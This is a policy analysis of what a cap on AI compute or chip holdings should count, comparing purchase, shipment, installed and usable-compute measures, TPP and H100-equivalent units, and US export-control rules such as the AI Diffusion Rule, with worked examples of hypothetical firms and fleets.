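# What Should a Cap on AI Compute or Chip Holdings Measure?

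## What a compute cap is for and what it can count

A compute cap limits how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) a party, such as a company, laboratory or country, may hold, buy or use. Most of that computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres, so a cap usually starts from a count of chips or of the work they can do. The rule's drafters have to choose what to count: the chips a party has bought, the chips a manufacturer has shipped to it, the chips' rated speed, the chips that have electricity and are running, or all the computing the party can use, including rented machines.

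An invented case shows how much these counts can differ. Firm A buys 100,000 AI chips. It has 100 megawatts (MW) of power, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts (kW) including cooling and networking, so A can run about 66,700 chips and the rest sit in storage. Firm B buys 60,000 chips, has power for all of them, and rents another 60,000 from a cloud company. If a regulator caps purchases at 80,000 chips per firm, A is over the limit and B is under it, although B can use nearly twice as many chips as A.

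| What a cap of 80,000 counts | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | 100,000 (over) | 60,000 (under) |
| Chips owned and running | about 66,700 (under) | 60,000 (under) |
| Chips the firm can use, including rented ones | about 66,700 (under) | 120,000 (over) |

The power figure is realistic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW a chip. Newer hardware needs more power. A current Nvidia rack of 72 chips can draw up to 142 kW, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. At almost 2 kW a chip, A's 100 MW would run about 50,000 of them at most.

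### Why anyone can count chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI work, which excludes gaming cards and phone processors. Pilz and colleagues used more exact criteria for chips missing from their reference list. They looked for four features: support for the low-precision number formats common in AI training, dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, high memory bandwidth, and past use in training at least one notable model.

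In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through its hardware. Data and algorithms can be copied with almost no effort and can't be taken back once published. Chips are physical objects, and they listed four properties that make chips easier to govern. Large clusters use so much electricity and need such big buildings that outsiders can detect them. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. Inspectors can measure a chip's specifications. Finally, very few companies make chips. At the time, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply.

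Later counts support part of this. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's cumulative stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to compare how many chips can be traced to an owner and how many to a location. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The facilities it had located housed only 15 per cent of the total, though it had searched only for large sites. Public information therefore already gives a fair idea of who owns the chips, but a much poorer idea of where they are and whether they are running.

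### Stocks, flows, rates and totals

A cap can limit a firm's stock of chips, which is what it holds on a given day, or its flow, which is what it buys or receives over a period. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures a flow, because it tracks chips sold or shipped over time. Adding up the years and subtracting chips that have broken or gone out of service gives a rough stock. A cap on buying more than 25,000 chips a year doesn't limit existing holdings, and a firm that starts with none can own 100,000 after four years without breaking it.

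FLOP counts the arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which hardware can perform them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at that rate for a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run, the computation that produces an AI model.

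A cap can apply to either quantity. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes a FLOP cap, such as 10²¹ operations a month, from a hardware cap, such as 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would allow a party 5 H100s or 16 A100s. On his figures, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If Firm A's 66,700 running chips were H100s, they would need about 174 days at full speed to perform 10²⁷ operations, and about twice as long at half speed. A hardware cap therefore slows a training run but does not limit its size unless it comes with a time limit. Barnett notes that researchers under a cap could run their hardware for longer.

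### From order to use

Chips are ordered, shipped, installed, connected to power, made available and then used, and the count can change at each of these stages.

An order may be for chips that do not exist yet, and the buyer may still cancel or postpone it. In August 2026, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), announced that they would deploy two million more chips in 2027 and 2028. IBTimes UK points out that this is a plan, not evidence of installed capacity.

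Shipment leaves a firmer record, because vendors book revenue when they deliver. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates mainly on that recorded revenue. But the vendor's immediate customer may be a server assembler, so a chip can count as delivered before its eventual owner receives it. Some chips are missing from official records altogether, and Epoch AI keeps a separate estimate for Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

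According to Epoch AI, installation adds weeks or months more, and that assumes the building is ready, which it often isn't. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, citing Bloomberg, reported that only 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts of US capacity planned for the year were under construction.

Chips can also sit idle for lack of electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in, as TechRadar reported. Business Insider reviewed internal emails in which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expected about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and projected another $3 billion a month after that. Some sites had floor space for the racks but no power to run them, so finished equipment waited in warehouses, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos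 servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). Amazon rejects the suggestion that it has no deployment plan and says keeping hardware close to where it will go is good practice. The reports do not establish that all the incoming racks are idle. The press calls such hardware "dark GPUs", after the graphics processing units that make up most AI chips. Singh (2026), in *What are dark GPUs*, explains that grid connections and approvals can take years, while chips arrive on the vendor's schedule. Nobody seems to have a reliable industry-wide total of chips waiting for power.

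Even when a chip is running, its owner may not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and either can be larger. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use a large part of Google's chips because Google rents them to customers or assigns them to other internal work. At this stage, a firm's count can rise as well as fall, and Firm B's 60,000 rented chips are included for the first time. This count is close to deliverable capacity, the amount of computing a holder can run within a stated period.

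Actual use lowers the figure further, because rated speed is a maximum and chips perform fewer operations in practice. Jürgen Hatheier of Ciena told City AM, in *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, that chips spend half their working time waiting for data. Ciena sells networking equipment and gains if buyers believe him, so his number is better read as a claim about the size of the problem than as a measurement.

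### Three purposes

A cap's purpose determines which of these stages it should count. People propose limits on compute for at least three reasons, and a chip that matters a great deal for one may matter little for another.

One purpose of a cap is to limit the largest training run, on the view that the most capable models carry the most serious risks. The relevant quantity is the number of chips a party can use on a single job, multiplied by how long it can use them. Firm A's stored chips don't count until A has power for them, while Firm B's rented chips count in full if B can link them to its own. Counting chips site by site may not be enough, because Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards spreading one training run over several locations.

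Export controls aim instead to limit a rival's total computing power, including what its companies rent abroad. The total matters partly because AI systems need compute to run as well as to train. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and AWS that running models accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the workload. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas doubts that the total is the right target. He projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China roughly 4.6 million, but argued that this comparison misses the decisive question of whether China can gather enough of its chips in one laboratory to match the best American models. His argument is strong if the contest is over training the single best model, but much weaker if the advantage comes from running AI widely across an economy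 or an army, which takes many chips but doesn't require them to be in one place.

The remaining purpose is to stop one holder from controlling supply that others need. Chips are rival goods, meaning that while one party uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. A cap with this purpose would measure a holder's share of the available supply, including chips in storage. Firm A's 33,300 idle chips train no model, but no competitor can buy them, so a regulator worried about hoarding would count every one. A holder can keep chips from others without bad intent. IBTimes UK describes early ordering as a rational way to secure scarce equipment, but it has the same effect on everyone further back in the queue.

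### Caps and trigger thresholds

A cap is a level that a party may not exceed. Many rules that people loosely call compute limits instead set a trigger threshold, a level above which a duty begins. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure its systems, but it may still train a model a hundred times larger.

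A cap needs a better measure than a trigger does. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look, but argue against using it to decide which safety measures a developer must take, because it tracks risk only crudely. If the measure is poor, a harmless firm has to do some paperwork under a trigger, but loses its chips or its training run under a cap. A dangerous firm that stays under the cap may also face no further scrutiny.

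Some proposals limit both total computation, in FLOP, and hardware capacity, in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the levels in several draft international agreements. One, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Aguirre's proposal has the same two levels for FLOP but sets both hardware levels ten times higher. The hardware ban would apply above about 10,000 H100s under the Miotti proposal and above about 100,000 under Aguirre's. Firm A, with its 66,700 chips running, would breach the Miotti ban but would need only a licence under Aguirre's proposal.

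### Five tests for a measure

Heim and Koessler judge training compute by a list of desirable features, most of which apply to any quantity a cap might count. Five tests are enough to judge such a quantity.

1. Closeness to the purpose: does the number rise and fall with the thing the rule is meant to limit? Harithas complains of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easy to quantify. Chips bought are a fair guide to who controls supply and a poor guide to who can train the largest model.

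2. Ease of checking: can an outsider confirm the number without taking the holder's word for it? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rest on self-reported training compute, with no independent technical means of verifying it.

3. Resistance to gaming: can a party lower its count without giving up any computing? Firm B manages this under a purchase cap simply by renting. Heim and Koessler rate training compute well here, because a developer who cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model.

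4. Timeliness: does the number arrive while a regulator can still act on it? Orders come months ahead of any computing. The operations in a training run are final only when the run ends, although developers plan large runs closely enough to estimate the total beforehand.

5. Durability: does the limit keep its meaning as technology changes? Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a fixed cap of 80,000 chips would allow about four times as much computing after three years. A cap in FLOP avoids this problem and meets another, since Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that any fixed threshold will age in this way, and want regulators to have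 the power to revise it quickly.

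## Adding up different chips

A cap counted in chips loosens as hardware improves, so a cap on a mix of chips needs a unit that gives faster chips more weight. Most candidate units start from the peak speed that manufacturers publish. Four Nvidia chips show how much the details matter: the H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300, from its successor, Blackwell.

### Total processing performance

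US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, introduced the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulates a chip can perform per second at its peak. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in AI calculations. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, its rating is the sum of theirs.

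AI chips can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or, on the newest models, 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving their length typically doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, which cancels out this gain. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. At 8 bits it performs 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. The small difference comes from rounding.

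The speeds and memory figures below come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Some are the paper's figures for eight-chip servers, divided by eight.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | Same, 4-bit | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | not supported | 15,832 | about 3.4 |
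| H200 | 1,979 | not supported | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 8 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 8 |

When a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS takes the highest value, so the B300 rates 50% higher than the B200. The two are equally fast at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the B200 doubles its speed and the B300 triples it.

BIS also counts only dense calculations. Many AI chips can skip zeros in suitably arranged ("sparse") data, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, lists a B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, about twice IFP's figure. Confusing the sparse and dense ratings, which is easy to do, would produce a gap of about that size.

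TPP describes one chip, but the ratings of several chips are easy to add. Licence applicants already calculate an aggregate TPP for each export item by summing the ratings of its chips, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile.

### H100-equivalents

To express a fleet in H100-equivalents, analysts divide its rating by that of one H100, and the answer depends on which rating they pick.

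| Basis of comparison | One B200 equals | One B300 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 2.3 H100s | 2.3 H100s |
| TPP | 2.3 H100s | 3.4 H100s |
| 4-bit speed against the H100's 8-bit speed | 4.5 H100s | 6.8 H100s |

xAI's Colossus is a real case. IFP puts it in June 2025 at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, a Blackwell product that IFP rates at 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 10,000 at 4 bits. That is 230,000 chips. At 8-bit speeds it comes to about 276,000 H100-equivalents, and with the GB200s at 4-bit speeds, about 352,000. Under a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents, xAI would be either comfortably compliant or well over the limit, without moving a single chip.

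Comparisons between countries also depend on which chip speed is counted. IFP estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much AI computing as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwells are counted at their 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much if they are counted at their 4-bit speed. Its earlier estimate in TPP was 31 times. If a treaty limited China's new computing to 3 per cent of the US amount, China would exceed the limit on the 8-bit count but comply on the 4-bit count.

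The right format depends on which ones developers use, and the evidence on that is changing. In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model whose training used Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers in its GPT-OSS model, but mixed them with longer ones, so the arithmetic still ran on the chips' 8-bit circuits. ChinaTalk, writing later, says developers are training newer models at 4 bits. New formats have taken three to four years to spread in the past, according to Epoch AI data that IFP cites. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by naming one format in the rule, but will have to revisit the choice every few years.

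Adding up TPP also requires a cut-off to exclude weak chips. ChinaTalk puts a typical car microcontroller at about 0.12 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is a TPP of 3.84. A billion of them would have the same total TPP as 240,000 H100s, though nobody could train a large language model on them. BIS avoids this problem by leaving out chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

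### What peak performance leaves out

Peak speed is what a chip's arithmetic circuits could do if data always arrived in time. Often it doesn't.

The clearest comparison is between the H100 and H200, which have identical TPP because they use the same logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic. But the H200 has six stacks of newer memory and the H100 has five stacks of an older type. IFP reports that this gives the H200 double the memory capacity and 40 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic.

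Suppose an H100 and an H200 each run a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all 70 GB, which takes about 20 milliseconds on the H100 and 15 on the H200. It also has to perform about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which takes 0.07 milliseconds on either chip. The H200 can therefore produce up to 69 tokens a second and the H100 up to about 49. On both chips, the circuits that TPP measures are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

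Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because one pass through the model can then produce a token for each of them. Memory capacity limits the number of users, since each conversation needs some memory of its own, and a 70 GB model leaves little room for conversations on an H100. According to IFP, the H200's larger memory doubles the output on Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of this size. In training, however, arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck, so the two chips should train at about the same rate.

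Links between chips matter once a job is too big for one chip. ChinaTalk notes that eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 TB/s, but only 14.4 TB/s of bandwidth between chips. Nvidia sells H200s in tightly linked groups of 8 and some Blackwells in groups of 72. On one demanding task, which required a very large model to answer quickly, Nvidia reported that the share of their rated speed that H200s used fell by a factor of 3.5 as the cluster grew from 8 chips to 64. IFP adds that most training and much everyday use don't need such large groups.

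Sources disagree about how much the links between chips matter. ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. It argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because the second would lose too much time passing data between chips. IFP, comparing H200s with the newer Blackwells, argues almost the opposite, that a buyer can connect enough of the older chips to match a leading training cluster at roughly 50 per cent extra cost. Both can be right if the effect depends on how much weaker the chips are. Chips one generation behind make training more expensive, while a fleet made up mostly of much weaker chips may not work as a single training system. H100-equivalents are therefore fairly reliable for adding up chips of similar age and type, and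 become less reliable as the mix widens.

Software can lower performance too. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's rated speed, but IFP describes its software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, particularly in large clusters. IFP also says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the government pushed it to work with Huawei.

Utilisation, the operations a chip actually performs divided by those it is rated for, captures all of these losses in one figure. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Measuring NPU Performance*, a vendor's article, points out that a processor running at 90 per cent can do the work of two similar ones at 45 per cent. But utilisation depends on the job and on the holder's engineers as well as on the chip. If a cap applied to TPP multiplied by utilisation, a firm could report low utilisation, buy the extra chips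 this allowed, and then fix its software.

### Two fleets with the same TPP

Fleet X has 10,000 B200s and Fleet Y has 22,700 H200s. A cap on aggregate TPP would treat them as equals.

| | Fleet X (B200) | Fleet Y (H200) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 360 million | 359 million |
| Training utilisation (assumed) | 40% | 35% |
| Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits | 64 days | 74 days |
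| Combined memory bandwidth | 80,000 TB/s | 109,000 TB/s |
| Most tokens per second, 70 GB model, one user per chip | 1.14 million | 1.56 million |
| Maximum power of the servers | 17.9 MW | 28.9 MW |

Fleet X is better for training and Fleet Y for running models. X's advantage depends on the assumption that Y has lower utilisation, because Y has to coordinate more than twice as many chips in smaller groups. At equal utilisation, the fleets would be equally good for training. Y's advantage in running models is firmer, since it follows from the memory figures, but it holds for a model that fits on one chip. X could be better for a much larger model that had to reply quickly. Y also needs about 60 per cent more power, so a holder short of electricity might be unable to use Y's advantage.

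### Why regulators added second criteria

Export controls set thresholds for individual chips. If a threshold covers only TPP, a buyer can get around it by ordering more, smaller chips. BIS closed most of this gap in 2023 by also setting thresholds on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic silicon made with modern (non-planar) transistors.

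A chip with a TPP of 16,000 and 800 square millimetres of silicon that counts towards performance density has a density of 20. If the designer splits the design into ten equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600, far below the main threshold of 4,800, but still has a density of 20. BIS controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all ten need a licence. Splitting the design into eleven would bring each chip below 1,600 and out of the rule, though the buyer would have more chips to connect. Other thresholds cover less dense chips. One starts at a TPP of 2,400, just above the 2,368 of Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip cut down to comply with the controls.

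A cap on a holder's total doesn't need a performance density criterion, which solves a problem that arises from judging chips one at a time. Ten chips rated at 1,600 each add up to 16,000, and the total would be the same if the manufacturer divided the silicon differently.

How a rule combines its criteria matters as much as how many it has. Adding a second criterion makes a rule easier to avoid if a chip must meet both to be covered, but harder if meeting either is enough. Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it had both high processing performance and fast links to other chips, so designers could avoid the requirement by slowing the links. The 2023 rule dropped the link criterion, as the National Law Review reported, and covered any chip that exceeded either the performance threshold or the density threshold.

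In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, when it is sold by itself. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports that the limit is 2 GB per second per square millimetre and that, according to BIS, every stack then in production exceeded it.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published that January, also includes a threshold for memory bandwidth. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to export advanced AI chips to China or Macau. The rule allows case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is a chip's main working memory, and the total includes memory inside and outside the chip's package. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800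 GB per second, while the B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000.

BIS gave no reason for the bandwidth limit, but the limit would matter if, for example, a manufacturer combined the H200's logic with the B200's memory. The chip's TPP would still be 15,832, so the TPP limit alone would allow it, even though it could produce up to 114 tokens a second in the 70 GB example instead of 69.

Applicants must also report the bandwidth of the chip's links, the capacity of the memory in its package and its peak power. An independent US laboratory must check the chip's main specifications, though it may test a sample. BIS collects five numbers about each chip but sets fixed limits on only two, and those limits determine the kind of review an application gets. A separate condition on volume uses aggregate TPP.

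### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that different people can calculate it and get the same answer. The 2022 rule used a forerunner of TPP, and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations". BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide, then decided to simplify the calculation instead. A firm planning purchases two years ahead can calculate its aggregate TPP from datasheets, and a laboratory can test whether the datasheets are right.

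For years, US export controls on computers used an index called composite theoretical performance. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials dropped the index because it had fallen behind computer design and rated systems built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to specialised supercomputers that mattered far more for national security. This was partly because the index counted calculations on short numbers towards the score.

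The replacement counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and weighted processors by the share of peak speed they had reached on relevant applications. This was a sensible correction for the scientific computing of 2006, but AI developers then moved to 16 bits and below, which the formula ignores, and BIS had to write another one for AI chips. Tuning the formula closely to the work of its day made it more accurate for that work but unsuitable for AI.

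A workload-based index, which would weight each type of chip by its test results on standard tasks, would have this problem in a stronger form. By 8-bit speed, one GB200 equals 2.5 H200s, but Nvidia's marketing claims 30 times the performance for running models. IFP found that a factor of 2 in that claim came from comparing 4-bit with 8-bit calculations, and another 3.5 from choosing a task that needs fast links among many chips. Removing both leaves a ratio of about 4.3. A holder of 10,000 GB200s might therefore count as having 25,000, 43,000 or 300,000 H200s. The choice of task would matter more than the level of the cap, and manufacturers would have a strong reason to lobby over it. Better software would also raise the scores of chips already in use, so a firm could exceed its cap without buying anything.

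A middle course is to cap two totals, aggregate TPP and combined memory bandwidth. If a regulator limited each holder to a TPP of 400 million and a bandwidth of 100,000 TB/s, Fleet X would satisfy both limits and Fleet Y would have to give up about 1,900 of its H200s. The second total adds little work for inspectors, because anyone who knows which chips a party holds can add up both from datasheet figures.

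John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed a similar cap in December 2025. It would hold China's total AI computing to 10 per cent of US capacity, with allowance for memory and network bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk, his later bill, the SCALE Act, drops the total and would instead permit exports of chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. ChinaTalk prefers this target because it is narrower and easier to observe. The bill still needs a definition of performance, since the H100 and H200 are either equal or 40 per cent apart depending on the definition used.

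A cap on training runs can use a single total of the chips' computing performance at a stated number format, with little loss of accuracy if the chips are of similar age and have similar interconnects. If the cap is also meant to limit how widely a party can run its models, it needs a separate total for memory bandwidth. Workload tests are more useful for checking every year or two whether these totals still track real performance than for scoring each party's chips.

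## Counting purchases and shipments

A cap needs a unit and a point at which a chip starts to count. The earliest workable point is the sale. A purchase count totals the chips buyers have ordered, and a shipment count totals the chips sellers have sent them. The United States has written two such caps for AI chips, one on most countries in January 2025 and one on China in January 2026.

### The case for counting sales

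Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a regulator with accurate sales records from Nvidia and its rivals knows about most of these chips without visiting a data centre. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes a similar concentration in high-bandwidth memory, which has three major suppliers, two of them with close to 80 per cent of the market.

The paperwork can be fairly light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, part of the January 2025 rule, let a buyer in most countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Before shipping, the exporter had to obtain a signed certificate that the buyer had not yet reached the limit, and then send BIS a copy within 30 days. The certificates were important because a buyer may use several sellers, who cannot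 see one another's records. Shipments of about 200 H100s or more also required advance notice, and buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the limit. Exporters entered a separate code for these orders in their export filings, according to the filer notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*.

A limit on sales also takes effect before anyone depends on the chips. If BIS refuses a licence, the seller still has the chips and can offer them to someone else. A regulator that finds a company over the cap after the chips are installed has to make it switch off machines that may be serving customers and may be in another country. For a government trying to limit what foreigners hold, the sale may be the last point at which it can easily enforce its own law.

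### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with large exceptions. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy chips almost freely for use in those countries. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country received a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

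At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 49,900 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country and said that governments could double the number by signing security agreements with the United States. The allocation was a true cap because BIS would presume approval of licences until a country had used it up, and deny them afterwards.

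It is hard to tell what the cap counted. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the allocation a "cumulative maximum installed base" and said that chips would stop counting if their owner lost, damaged, moved or resold them. That describes a stock of working chips. But BIS planned to measure progress by adding up the TPP it had licensed, using purchase orders from the applications. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) meanwhile told the public that exports would count against the allocations.

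Suppose BIS licenses 45,000 H100s for one country. Six months later, sellers have shipped 30,000 of them and 1,000 of those have failed.

| What BIS counts | Chips counted | Allocation left |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 45,000 | about 4,900 |
| Shipments | 30,000 | about 19,900 |
| Installed base | 29,000 at most | about 20,900 |

A buyer who now applies for 10,000 more is refused under the licence count but approved under the other two. BIS had already reduced this problem by requiring a firm purchase order with each application and limiting most licences to one year, which would discourage speculative applications. Even so, an order that fell through could keep another buyer out for most of a year, which is a long time in this market.

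The allocation also left out many chips, because small orders under the licence exception did not count towards it. The exception limited each buyer to 26.9 million TPP but did not limit the number of buyers in a country. Ten buyers each taking their full allowance for three years would receive a total of about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the country's whole allocation. This could happen without anyone splitting orders to evade the rule, for example if the buyers were unconnected universities and hospital groups. BIS justified the exception by saying that these quantities were far too small to train the most advanced models. That reasoning makes sense if the aim is to limit the largest training run, but the exception makes the allocation a poor measure of a country's total computing power.

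BIS also gave separate allowances to companies that met its security conditions. A company approved for one country could hold 633 million TPP there in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. Several such companies could operate in the same country, and none of their chips counted towards the country's 790 million. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies were limited by share instead, and could put up to 7 per cent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. The figure of 50,000 chips per country therefore covered only chips that did not fall under the rules for small buyers or approved companies.

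The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it, as reported in WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The government then worked on a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that offered faster approval for up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and required talks between governments if one organisation wanted 200,000 or more in a country. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft in March 2026.

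BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of a rule on remote access to chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the new rule, BIS acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). So there is no record of how often BIS would have turned buyers away, or which of its three counts it would have used when they gave conflicting results.

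### What 790 million TPP buys

Newer chips have higher ratings, so the same allocation buys fewer of them. The table uses the chip figures from the previous section.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips allowed | Combined 8-bit speed (H100 fleet = 100) | Combined memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 100 | about 170,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 100 | about 240,000 |
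| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 100 | about 176,000 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 14,600 | 67 | about 117,000 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* treats this as a serious defect. It estimates that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, a higher-rated version of the B300. If performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, it expects the same allocation to cover only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. On this view, a cap that looks generous at first becomes more and more restrictive.

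Most of this objection rests on mistaking the number of chips for the amount of computing power. A country that buys 21,900 B200s gets the same TPP and 8-bit speed as one that buys 49,900 H100s, and slightly more memory bandwidth. The B200s also need less electricity, drawing at most about 39 MW at the server ratings used for the two fleets above, compared with about 64 MW for H200s bought under the same allocation.

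The B300's higher TPP, by contrast, reflects only faster 4-bit work. A country that uses its allocation on B300s and works mainly at 8 bits therefore gets a third less computing than it would from H100s. CSIS's complaint is valid here, but the problem is TPP as a unit, because counting running chips in TPP would produce the same loss.

Because the largest AI systems elsewhere were growing quickly, one question is whether the fixed country allocations should also have risen over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allowance for approved companies to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, aiming to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size BIS expected the most advanced models to need. A whole country's allocation was larger than one approved company's in the first quarter of 2025, but would have been less than a sixth as large by 2027. BIS also wrote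 that it wanted the country allocations to encourage companies to seek approval, and a fixed allocation puts steadily more pressure on them to do so.

So the falling relative value looks at least partly intended. It fits the aim of keeping unapproved buyers away from frontier training, but fits less well with the White House's other stated aim of leaving enough chips for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Their needs depend on how many people use AI, and could easily grow while the allocation stayed the same. BIS promised to review allocations annually but set no figure for any year after 2027.

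### Half of American shipments

BIS based its next cap, in the January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips, on shipments to customers in the United States. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must show that exports of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50 per cent of what customers in the United States have received for use there.

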